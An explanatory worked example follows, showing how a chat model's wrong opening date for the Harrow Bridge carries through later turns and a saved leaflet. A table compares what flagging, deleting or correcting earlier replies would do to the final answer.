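In turn one, the user asks when the Harrow Bridge opened. The passage gives 1932, but the model answers 1941, and the software saves that answer in a draft leaflet. In turn two, the user asks how long construction took. A new passage gives 1929 as the year work began, and the model replies that work began then and took twelve years because of the war. In turn three, the user asks whether the Harrow Bridge is older than the Mill Bridge, and the search returns only a passage that dates the Mill Bridge to 1936.

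| Intervention | What the model reads in turn three, besides the 1936 passage | Probable reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both false replies | The Mill Bridge is older (false) |
| Flag without the right date | Both false replies and a note that 1941 is wrong | Uncertain: it may guess, or still rely on 1941 |
| Flag with the right date | Both false replies and a note that gives 1932 | The Harrow Bridge is older (true) |
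| Delete the first reply | "Work began in 1929 and took twelve years" | The Mill Bridge is older (false) |
| Delete both replies | Only the user's questions | A guess, unless the model searches again |
| Check turn one and correct it | 1932, and a building time of three years | The Harrow Bridge is older (true) |
| Check turn one and only remove the date | No opening date, and 1929 as the start of work | It can't tell, unless the model searches again |

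Deleting only the first reply fails because the model can work out the false date again from the second. Flagging the error and giving the right date produces a correct answer in turn three, but the war and the twelve years remain in the history and could reappear in turn four.

A check that runs only in turn three would come too late to help much, because the statement that the Mill Bridge is older contains no date to compare, and the passage that would refute it was discarded after turn one. A check in turn two would also need that passage to notice that twelve years is wrong.

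The leaflet still gives 1941 after every flag and deletion in the table. Only a check that runs before the software saves the first reply would keep the wrong date out of the leaflet. If a developer instead changed the date to 1932 in the first reply but not in the leaflet, the model would answer turn three correctly, but nothing in the conversation would suggest that the leaflet was wrong.
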